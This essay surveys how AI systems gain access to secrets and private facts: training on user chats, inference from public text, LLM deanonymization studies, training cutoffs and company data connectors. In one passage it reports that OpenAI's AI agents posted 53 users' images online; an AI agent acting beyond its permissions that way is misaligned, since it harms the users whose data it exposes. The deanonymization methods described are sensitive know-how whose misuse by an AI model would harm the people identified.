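Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Under the new policy, it may train on them unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving users a choice. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, and after that had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they don't.

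Since December 16, 2025, Meta has also used people's chats with Meta AI to choose the ads and recommendations they see, and they cannot opt out (Fortune, 2025). Naidu (2025) points out in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including in messages. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

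The companies describe several safeguards. OpenAI removes account details before training, then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic also trains its models not to repeat personal details. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but still warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

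Critics doubt that this is enough. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* objects to vague wording, such as policies saying that a company "may" train on chats when it already does. Messages can also identify people after names are removed. For example, a message about selling the only bakery in a small town identifies the owner to anyone who lives there. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company's anonymized data may still contain personal details (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images online from accounts that allowed training. It could not link the images back to accounts and had most of them taken down.

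OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in new training but does not remove them from models it has already trained (Anthropic, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

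A company's promises may also be hard to enforce if it fails. Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or license. In tests by two consumer groups, one of its chatbots had posed as a therapist and promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models. The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and on October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require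 one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

People's ordinary mail is still the largest store of private information, and AI agents now give developers a way to reach it. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services, such as files in Google Drive, from training unless a user copies it into a chat. Several other technology companies had planned to train on data that their agents extracted from users' private messages, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on December 4. The commission, which is the lead EU privacy regulator for these companies, told them that this would break EU law, and they committed not to do it. It was particularly concerned about the people writing to these users, who probably don't know that an agent is reading their messages. EU law may not protect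 people elsewhere, so the companies might still train on mail from other countries.

Even when developers train on private chats, the model is unlikely to learn much about any one person. Filters remove many of the details, a fact that appears once usually has little effect on the weights, and a negotiation discussed in a chat may be over before the new model is ready. The developer's servers, however, hold the actual text, and anyone with access can search it. If a buyer and a seller both ask the same assistant for advice, its developer may have both of their price limits on file. The model advising the seller would normally not have the buyer's limit, because memory features draw on a user's own earlier chats.

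## What can be worked out from public text

A seller who can't read the buyer's mail may still be able to estimate the buyer's limit from published accounts, or from what the buyer paid for something similar last year. The argument from missing information holds only if such deductions fail for the facts that decide contests. The American government tested this with people in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers have since tested it with language models. Whether the deductions fail depends mostly on the kind of secret.

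### How much a text can reveal

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what anyone can deduce from a text. It measures uncertainty in bits. A fact with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits of uncertainty, so a coin toss has one bit and a four-digit code drawn at random has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3. Let S be the secret, T the public text and G whatever a reader produces from the text, such as a guess. The mutual information I(S; T) is the number of bits by which reading T reduces uncertainty about S, on average. If T is the reader's only source of information about S, then

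I(S; G) ≤ I(S; T)

Processing public text can't yield more information about a secret than the text contains. A reader draws a conclusion G from the public text T, so T and G together reveal exactly as much about the secret S as T alone. They also reveal at least as much as G alone, so G can't reveal more than T. This proof doesn't depend on the reader's ability, so the limit is the same for a student and a superhuman AI system.

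Suppose a bank's computer draws a customer's four-digit code at random. Nothing published depends on the draw, so public text gives no information about the code, and even the best guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If customers pick their own codes, many choose 1234 or a birthday, so a good reader of text about people's habits would have better odds.

Suppose a competitor's new product could have any of 10,000 designs, all equally likely at first. Its weight, its price and a supplier's catalog, all public, rule out all but three designs, which remain equally likely. The public text has supplied about 11.7 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify the design. A reader who overlooks the catalog and still has 20 designs to choose from will guess right one time in 20. A more capable reader would notice the catalog and guess right one time in three, but no reader could do better from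 the same text.

The inequality applies only to reading. Someone who has narrowed the options to three designs can build and test them, and each result adds information that no text contained. As with the failed recipes, a shorter list saves tests. Finding the right design among three takes two tests on average, compared with about 5,000 among all 10,000. Public text can therefore make a secret easy to discover through testing, even if it doesn't reveal the secret.

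### Compilation

Josh Wallin warned Lawrence that harmless declassified pieces can add up to a secret, which is known as compilation or the mosaic effect. For example, a random four-digit code such as 7310 can be split into a random number, such as 4125, and the number that must be added to it to get the code, 3185. If totals above 9999 start again from zero, either number alone gives no information about the code, but the two together give all 13.3 bits.

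The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that meets the usual standard for classification. The previous order used the same words. While that order was in force, the Navy told the officials who write its classification guides to consider compilation because it was storing and sending so much data, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

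*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article for classification specialists, argues that classifying a compilation of unclassified items is usually futile. An adversary can collect the same items and arrange them in the same way, so classifying the government's copy costs money without protecting the information. The chapter instead recommends the US Department of Energy's "keystone principle", under which at least one part of a classified whole must stay classified. An official protecting a code split into two numbers would therefore withhold one of them. The chapter makes an exception for compilations to which the compiler adds something, such as an expert's judgment of which items matter.

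For several years the Pentagon published lists of the unclassified titles of its technical reports, then began classifying the lists because they showed where its research was heading. In a 1976 case, a federal court ordered it to release every unclassified entry, which meant the whole list.

However, the chapter wrongly argues that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing any number of them does none. The split code disproves this. The chapter's remedy also requires officials to foresee which pieces someone might combine. A puzzle it repeats about missile silos shows how hard it is to draw the line. If the location of one silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, are 23 locations classified, or 499? Rules like these probably did some good when collecting the pieces took a person weeks of work, but they will do less good against software that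 can read everything.

### Two government experiments

In 1951 the CIA paid a group at Yale University to find out what Soviet leaders could learn about American forces with very little spying. Sherman Kent, who worked in the CIA office that wrote the government's main intelligence estimates, later described the project in *The Yale Report*, an article the agency kept secret until 1994. According to Kent, the historian William Dunham recruited 15 researchers from history and six other departments, including classics and English. Only a few had any intelligence experience. They used only unclassified printed material and produced 627 pages in about ten weeks, with 99 person-weeks of work.

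The report gave the locations of about 251 army units, from an infantry division in Germany to an anti-aircraft battalion in the Panama Canal Zone. It also covered the Navy's ships, and the Air Force's aircraft and their production rates. It correctly identified the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as Secret.

Kent told the CIA's director that the Yale group's report was probably about 90% correct, a guess he made after going quickly through its conclusions with one of the researchers. President Truman then told reporters that 95% of "our secret information" had appeared in newspapers and magazines, which Kent thought might be a garbled version of his own remark. Truman's claim was misleading in any case, because most of the material came from the armed forces' own releases. Officials had told Congress or the press about it while other officials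 went on treating it as secret. So the Yale group mostly collected information and had little to deduce.

The exception was the number of atomic bombs, one of the country's most closely held secrets. A physicist in the group, who was not a weapons specialist, used an official history of the bomb project and a few articles to estimate that there were between 600 and 2,400 bombs, most likely about 1,500. More than 20 years later, an official who knew the real figure said that the estimate was too high. He said the physicist could have avoided the error but had missed two public sources, a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring and the US Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. Kent concluded that a better-informed reader could have worked out the number precisely. A system that had read nearly everything would have been much less likely to miss the two sources.

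The CIA also commissioned a study of what the Soviets would conclude about American intentions. The result was disappointing, and the agency filed it without circulating it. This is only weak evidence that intentions are harder to infer than military forces, because the agency had struggled to find people for the job and Kent thought it might have aimed too high.

Secrets are also much easier to infer in an open society than in a closed one. In 1948, American and British intelligence pooled everything they had on Soviet biological and chemical weapons and reported that they knew virtually nothing.

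The other experiment tested how far a country could get toward building nuclear weapons using open literature. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Another new PhD joined in 1965, and one of the first two later left. The laboratory ran calculations for them on its computers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

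The Nth Country Experiment ended in 1967 with a design that a veteran Livermore weapons designer told the team would have worked, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967) also told State Department colleagues that three young physicists, working part-time, had reached a workable design in about three years.

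The laws of physics, which are the same in every country, had already ruled out many of the designs the physicists might have considered. This is why an outsider can rediscover a weapon design that a government keeps secret, but not a random code. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. Kent points out that this was the most important secret about the atomic bomb, and that it was gone once the United States had used one.

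The result has limits. The physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the Livermore designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also produced only a design on paper. Obtaining the nuclear material is still the main barrier, and building a weapon takes practical skills that people learn by working alongside others. So keeping documents secret gave less protection than officials might have hoped, and more of the protection came from the need for nuclear material and practical skills.

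The government still withholds nearly all the details, including the list of public sources the physicists consulted. Each source is unclassified, but the selection reflects expert judgment about what was useful. *Classification of Compilations of Information* accepts that secrecy makes sense in that case.

### Personal facts and identities

Language models can now do similar work on ordinary people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and labeled eight attributes by hand wherever they could, including age, location, occupation and income. Then they asked nine models to infer the same attributes. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and the right answer was among their top three guesses up to 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

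In one example, a user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers at some intersections turn right from the left lane. Software that removes names and places from text didn't prevent such guesses, because it left in local slang and other clues. Models reproduced the Enron email addresses from memorized training data, but they can make these inferences about people who were never in that data.

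The 85% figure measures how often a model agrees with a careful person about things the comments reveal, because the researchers took the correct answers from their own reading of the comments. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 facts, but the researchers could label only 1,184. The comments apparently contained too little information for a person to judge the rest confidently, and the test does not show whether a model could have done better.

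A more recent study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), tried to identify people by name, not just infer their attributes. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model strip out names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It cost between $1 and $4 per person. The researchers think a human investigator could have used the same clues but might have needed hours, so AI has mainly made such work cheaper.

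These users were not trying to hide, and people who are would be harder to find. The researchers also tried the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. It correctly identified nine of 33 scientists and got two wrong, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of them.

A larger test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to match each to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Picking one account out of 89,000 takes about 16.4 bits of information, or 16 to 17 yes-or-no facts that each halve the number of candidates. A few details such as a city, an employer and a favorite programming language can supply much of that. The system found 45.1% of the accounts when the researchers set it to answer only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time. An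 older method that compared lists of such details found 0.1%.

The study also compared brief and longer reasoning by the model that checked the matches. With the system set to be right 90% of the time, the model found about 55% of the accounts either way. At 99%, longer reasoning raised the share from 36.0% to 45.1%, so it helped the model confirm matches. The lack of a gain at 90% is what one would expect near a limit, but the limit may have come from an earlier step, which passed only the 100 most similar accounts to the model.

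The amount people revealed made a much bigger difference. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a large movie forum and several smaller ones, and reduced each half to a list of movies with ratings and dates. The system then had to match the halves. Among users whose halves had only one movie in common, it found 3.1%, with 90% of its answers correct. Among those with ten or more in common, it found 48.1% using the same method. The researchers used models such as GPT-5.2, and newer ones would probably do better in both groups, but one popular movie will never be enough to identify someone.

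### Facts scattered through training data

In these tests the model had the relevant text in its context or could search for it. An unaided model has only its weights, so it would have to connect facts from separate training documents. Developers care whether a model can do this because hints of a dangerous fact could remain in a corpus after they remove the fact itself.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and a hidden one identified only by a label such as "City 50337". The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away. When asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

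Exact distances from three known cities are normally enough to locate a point on the globe. The distances in the test were slightly inaccurate, but the errors would largely average out over about 5,000 statements per place. The text therefore contained almost everything needed to name the city, and the model inferred much less than the text allowed. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 across the study's tasks.

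In another task, the models came closer to the limit set by the data. They trained on the results of single coin flips and then had to judge whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Any method needs at least 122 flips to tell these apart with 90% confidence. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a GPT-3.5 model's probabilities which coin it had seen.

The test only approximates the real problem, because the researchers added a clean set of clues about five world-famous cities and removed nothing from the models' original training data. Real clues would be rarer and buried among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would be dangerous.

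Later work has found the same ability in other forms. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to always choose the risky option, and that then described themselves as risky when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data supports. That would help a model piece together a fact from documents of uneven quality.

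The ability to infer unstated facts during training is probably of minor use to an AI system trying to learn a rival's secrets. An agent can instead find the scattered documents, put them in its context and reason about them step by step, as the Hacker News agent did. Inference during training matters more to developers, because a model could come to know something that no document states and no filter would catch.

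### Which secrets stay out of reach

A secret can be inferred when many public facts depend on it. Governments recruit, house and supply their forces partly in public, so a patient reader can piece together military capabilities. Designs have to obey physics and use parts that someone sells, which narrows the possibilities, and a person's town, job and tastes can together be enough to identify them. Better AI systems should recover more secrets of these kinds than the Yale researchers did in ten weeks, until the main limit is how little information the public text contains.

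Nobody can deduce an arbitrary choice, such as a random code or which of two sites an attacker picked by tossing a coin, until something that depends on the choice becomes public. If nobody has decided on a plan yet, there is nothing to deduce, and the plan is a mystery in Nye's sense.

Dates can be partly worked out, because circumstances rule out some days and someone then chooses among the rest. For the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies wanted moonlight the night before and a low tide soon after dawn, which left only about three days in early June. Someone with an almanac and a tide table could have found those days only by knowing what the Allies wanted, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the coastal defenses, expected them to land at high tide. Even a reader who guessed correctly could not have told which of those days the Allies would choose.

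A random cryptographic key that has never left any trace is as safe as the bank's code. But many systems publish one key and keep a matching one private, and the public key determines the private one. In the widely used RSA system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can work out that 15 is 3 times 5, but no known method can do the same for a 600-digit product in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out recovering the private key, because the public key contains all the information needed. Only the difficulty of the calculation protects it, and a more capable reasoner might find a faster method.

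Holders of other secrets can protect themselves by choosing at random more often, but some of their choices will be worse. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two sites, even the best reader can't predict the target better than chance, but half the time the attacker will choose the site that matters less.

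## Training cutoffs and out-of-date knowledge

Once an attacker has struck, anyone who follows the news knows the target. A language model without access to outside sources lacks this information if the attack came after its training cutoff. A model can therefore lack a fact because someone is hiding it or because it is too new, and the facts that decide contests are often both private and recent.

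### Why a model's knowledge stops

Developers mostly finish collecting a model's training text before the main training starts. Training then takes weeks or months, and testing the model's abilities and safety delays its release further. News from this period is usually left out, although the shorter training stages at the end can add some newer text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers rarely make major updates to a model after release, because further training is often impractical and can cause catastrophic forgetting.

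The table shows how long these steps took for four models from 2026. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's pages *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5* and OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement date for GPT-6 Astra comes from LLM Reference, a website that catalogs models. Where Anthropic gives only a month for the cutoff, the lag runs from the end of that month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag at release |
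|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |

Some earlier lags were much longer. According to dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in August 2024 with an October 2023 cutoff, and Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 with a December 2023 cutoff.

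A model's knowledge becomes more out of date the longer people use it. Anthropic plans to keep Claude Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its newest training data will be 14 months old. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud service will offer GPT-6 Astra until at least the same month, 16 months after the model's cutoff.

### Why the effective cutoff is earlier

A stated cutoff gives the date of the newest text in the corpus, but not how much text comes from each period. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given subject is reliable, is often earlier. Anthropic publishes two dates for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 trained on data up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable only up to February 2025. For Claude Fable 5.1 the two dates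 are the same.

Part of the gap exists because people keep writing about an event for years. The day after an election there are only news reports. Analyses, memoirs and encyclopedia entries come later, and each repeats the result. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) gives this as the reason a corpus holds too little text about the last months before its cutoff and models do worse on questions about them. The results in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) fit this explanation. Models were less likely to know newer medical guidelines, and accuracy fell roughly linearly, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

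Web crawls also contain a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text, so it should be lowest for the version closest to the text in the model's training data.

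Models trained on The Pile had the lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama models had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though their corpus included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text dated from before 2023. Crawls from later years still contained old versions of articles, and the deduplication software had missed copies that differed only slightly. The Pile's developers had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When other researchers trained a model on The Pile without the repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier.

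The gap persists in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five later models and combined the results with the earlier ones. Across 13 models, the estimated date was on average 2.71 years from the training cutoff. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is December 2023, was May 2019. Some of this difference is probably real, since the method dates the Wikipedia text a model has absorbed, which can be years older than the newest text in its corpus. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the difference as the method's error in estimating the cutoff.

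Llama 3.3 70B is a good example of how much the effective cutoff depends on the subject. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues asked the model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that would have been hard to answer in advance. Using a statistical method, they found that its scores dropped in February 2023 and again in September 2023. It declined to answer 96% of the questions about later events.

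*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 American facts tied to specific dates, including share prices, inflation figures and Federal Reserve decisions. Llama's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff.

Stronger models can have much smaller gaps between their stated cutoff and the actual end of their knowledge. GPT-5's knowledge of the financial figures ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. In the news test, Grok-4 scored well until November 2024, the cutoff its developer, xAI, had declared.

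Models may also learn the main facts of an event without the details. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321 new ones. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned of the reform. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the right new province for each of the 29 old provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. Even when the question mentioned the reform, they named the right new ward for an old one only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively. Several weaker models that named the right new province for most wards named the right new ward in at most 4% of cases. Official public tables list all of these changes.

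An event's date is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can answer questions about it. *FutureBench* (2026), a test with 3,629 questions on events up to April 2026, first checks which questions each model can answer unaided.

### Accuracy after the cutoff

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to write 31,510 questions from the daily news of January 2020 to December 2024. Each question treats an event as still in the future, such as which player will go on a baseball team's injured list before a given game. A model may have learned the answer in training if the event happened before its cutoff, but it has to forecast events after the cutoff.

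The eight models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, about the same as random guessing. On questions with four options, where random guessing gives 25%, average accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Refusals to predict counted as wrong answers, which pushed two models below 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

The decline often became steeper after the cutoff. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, answered 66.8% of the four-option questions correctly for 2022, 56.4% for 2023 and 51.6% for 2024. But on yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 declined more slowly after their cutoffs than before, perhaps because their scores were already approaching 50%.

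GPT-4 still did twice as well as guessing on the four-option questions for 2024, probably because many news events follow from what people already knew. Share prices and exchange rates are harder to forecast, and the drop is larger. In one of their tests, Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if it were the end of the month before each figure. They counted only the Federal Reserve decisions and the figures that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would score about 27%.

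| Model | Accuracy up to its effective cutoff | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 32% |

GPT-5 lost the most because it started with the most knowledge. A similar effect may explain why newer models, though more capable, often get worse faster after release, an earlier finding cited in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026).

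According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), a model's error in predicting ordinary text grows smoothly with the number of years between that text and the model's training text. The error grows faster when the text is later than the training text than when it is earlier.

### Models that misjudge the date

A model can also be wrong about how old its knowledge is. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by giving models the words "In 2019 there", varying the year, and checking whether the most likely next word was in the past tense, such as "was", or in the present or future. On average, the first year for which the present and future tenses became more likely than the past was within about ten months of the training cutoff. When asked the year directly, two models that had also been through assistant training both answered 2023, the year of their training cutoff.

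Telling the model the date only partly solves the problem. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the instructions, the models stated that year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7% of cases. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how Google's Gemini 3 kept stating that it was still 2024 and labeled the articles and pictures he supplied as fakes until he turned on its search tool.

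Models may keep giving an outdated fact even when they know the new one. Of the 20 models that knew about Vietnam's provincial reform, 14 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised that share to as much as 100%. Putting today's date in the standing instructions worked much less well. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers.

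Models are often wrong about their own cutoffs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, although OpenAI states July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues measured September 2023. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

There is less direct evidence about how well models judge the state of AI. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff came more than a month before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and four months before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. Most of the writing about AI in its training data presumably describes older, weaker systems, so without newer information it would probably underrate current ones. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident when predicting whether it would succeed at particular tasks. A model could make both mistakes, overrating its chances on one task while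 underrating what AI in general can do.

### How fast facts go out of date

How much a model's age matters depends on how often the facts in question change. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change λ times a year on average, independently of one another. In a short time dt, a fraction λ·dt of those still true will change. The share still true, S, then follows dS/dt = −λS, and after t years

S(t) = e^(−λt)

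If a company changes its prices twice a year, λ is 2, and 37% of the prices a model learned would still be right after six months and 14% after twelve. If a region's boundaries change once in fifty years, λ is 0.02, and 98% of the boundaries the model learned would still be right after twelve months.

The time t is measured from the effective cutoff for that subject, so using the stated cutoff gives the most favorable estimate. Even if GPT-6 Astra's knowledge extended to April 30, 2026, about half of the facts that change twice a year would have been out of date when OpenAI announced it 126 days later. For Claude Fable 5.1, after 63 days, the figure would have been about 29%.

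Most subjects mix facts that change quickly with facts that change slowly, so knowledge of them goes out of date quickly at first and then more slowly. If half the facts change twice a year on average and half change once in fifty years, 56% are still true after one year and 49% after two.

The formula fails when facts change together. Vietnam had kept the same 63 provinces since 2008, and anyone estimating λ from that record would have expected a model's knowledge of them to stay accurate for decades, but then 52 of them merged on the same day.

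### Search and other remedies

Web search is the most direct remedy, because it places current text in the model's context. Dai and colleagues tested a similar approach by supplying five news articles for each question, all published before the event it asked about. More recent articles helped more. Out-of-date articles sometimes hurt performance, and Llama 3 8B could do worse with articles older than its own cutoff than with none.

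When the researchers instead supplied the article that contained the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined somewhat on questions from later years. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated representations inside the models, but the later questions may also have been harder.

*OKBench* (2025), which builds new tests from each day's news, reports that models do much worse on new facts and that retrieval greatly narrows the gap between small and large models. A small model with a good search tool may therefore be nearly as useful as a large one for recent public facts.

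Search results can also conflict. Phan and Nguyen gave models both old and new passages about the same Vietnamese places, all accurate when written. Small models that hadn't known of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models that had. The five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the gap. More articles don't always help either. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of 500 forecasting questions, is subtitled "When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True".

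A search tool can't correct a model's out-of-date knowledge if the model doesn't use it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that the EU had made that level its limit in February 2024. The question didn't include a date, so nothing in it indicated that the answer might have changed.

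A model's claims about what it knows are an unreliable guide to when it should search. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know financial figures for periods up to early 2023, although its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing seven quarters earlier. If it searched only when it claimed not to know something, it would not have looked up the figures from those seven quarters. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and gave correct answers for 61% of the facts it claimed not to know, which would lead only to unnecessary searches.

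Developers can also release new models more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5, with a cutoff five months later than Fable 5's. A later stated cutoff doesn't guarantee a later effective one, but developers can influence both. For The Pile, repeating the newest copy of Wikipedia made the effective cutoff later. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the second stage of Olmo 2's main training, which used less but better text, moved the year implied by the smaller Olmo 2 model's verb tenses from 2021 to 2023.

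Continual learning would go further and keep training a model on new text after its release. Dai and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. Its main difficulty is again catastrophic forgetting. Changing a model's general sense of the date may also take far more text than adding a few facts. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on example conversations with the years shifted, only one model's verb tenses implied the new year.

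### Secrets that go out of date

Search can update a model only on information that someone has published. Prices offered to particular customers, the positions of military units and plans for the next quarter are usually private, and they change quickly. Suppose a rival's plan changes once a month on average (λ = 12 per year), and a copy leaks into a training corpus on the last day before the cutoff. The chance that the plan is still current at release is about 13% with Claude Fable 5.1's lag between cutoff and release, and under 2% with GPT-6 Astra's.

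If a long-lasting secret, such as a chemical formula or a weapon design, leaked into training data, it would still have almost all its value when the developer finished training and testing the model. Its owner therefore has more reason to worry about such a leak than the owner of a price list, which goes out of date sooner.

Someone who wants to know a rival's current prices or plans needs a current source, such as an informant or an intercepted message. A company that wants an AI system to use the company's own prices and plans can simply connect the system to the files that contain them.

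## How companies give AI systems access to internal data

A model doesn't need to have been trained on a company's current price list if it can read the list. Companies can give models such information in several ways, which differ in who approves the access and how long the information stays with the model or its provider.

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). These figures include people who ask a chatbot to polish a cover letter as well as people whose assistant searches the company's contracts, so they overstate how many have given a model internal data. There is less data on agents. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding the use of agents in some part of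 the business, and another 39% said theirs had begun experimenting with them. Both shares have probably grown since.

### From pasted text to fine-tuning

| Route | What the model sees | Who controls access | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | The text the employee pastes | The employee | Chat history; nothing in the weights |
| Retrieval over company files | A few passages per question | Whoever builds the search index | The index; nothing in the weights |
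| Connector | Results from live mail, chats or databases | The employee, the administrator and the software's vendor | Chat history; nothing in the weights |
| Agent with its own account | Whatever the account can open | The administrator | Logs and any changes the agent made; nothing in the weights |
| Memory between sessions | Notes saved from earlier work | The user or administrator | The notes, until someone deletes them; nothing in the weights |
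| Fine-tuning on company data | The training examples | Whoever chooses the examples | Changed weights |

Pasting data into a chatbot is the hardest route for a company to control, because employees can do it in a browser without approval. Samsung restricted its staff's use of AI chatbots in 2023 after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT.

Retrieval software splits the company's files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts an employee's question the same way and picks the passages, perhaps five or ten, whose numbers are closest. The software also has to record who may open each file and check this for every question. Without this check, any employee can get answers from the chief executive's files.

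A connector leaves the data where it is. It gives the model a list of operations, such as searching a mailbox or reading a database table. When the model requests one, the connector carries it out with the employee's login and adds the result to the model's context. Some connectors can also send mail or change records. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The programs that provide the operations are called servers, and by December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public ones.

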